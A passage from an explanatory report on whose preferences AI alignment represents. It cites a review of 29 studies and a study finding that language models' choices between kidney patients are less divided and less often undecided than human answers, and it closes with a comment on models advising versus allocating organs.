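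Wu and Bodhwani found 29 studies that stated both an aim and whose preferences they used. Only four tried to represent a range of views, and all four treated the population as a whole. None checked whether the range included the views of particular countries or social groups.

Language models' answers can be less divided than people's. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave models from 2024 and 2025 the same 14 choices between kidney patients that people had answered in an earlier study, repeating the set 60 times with each model. Among people, 17.3% of answers went against the majority choice, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% among the models. The models also seldom used the option to express indecision, such as by tossing a coin. Further training on a small number of human decisions brought their choices closer to people's and made them express indecision more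 often, but did not fully reproduce human uncertainty. Newer models may behave differently.

A confident answer from such a model can hide that about one person in six would disagree. This is fairly easy to fix while the model only gives advice, because it can explain both sides and leave the decision to the transplant team. If a hospital let the model allocate the kidney itself, the model would have to choose one patient, and its designers would need an aggregation rule, as a car's designers do.
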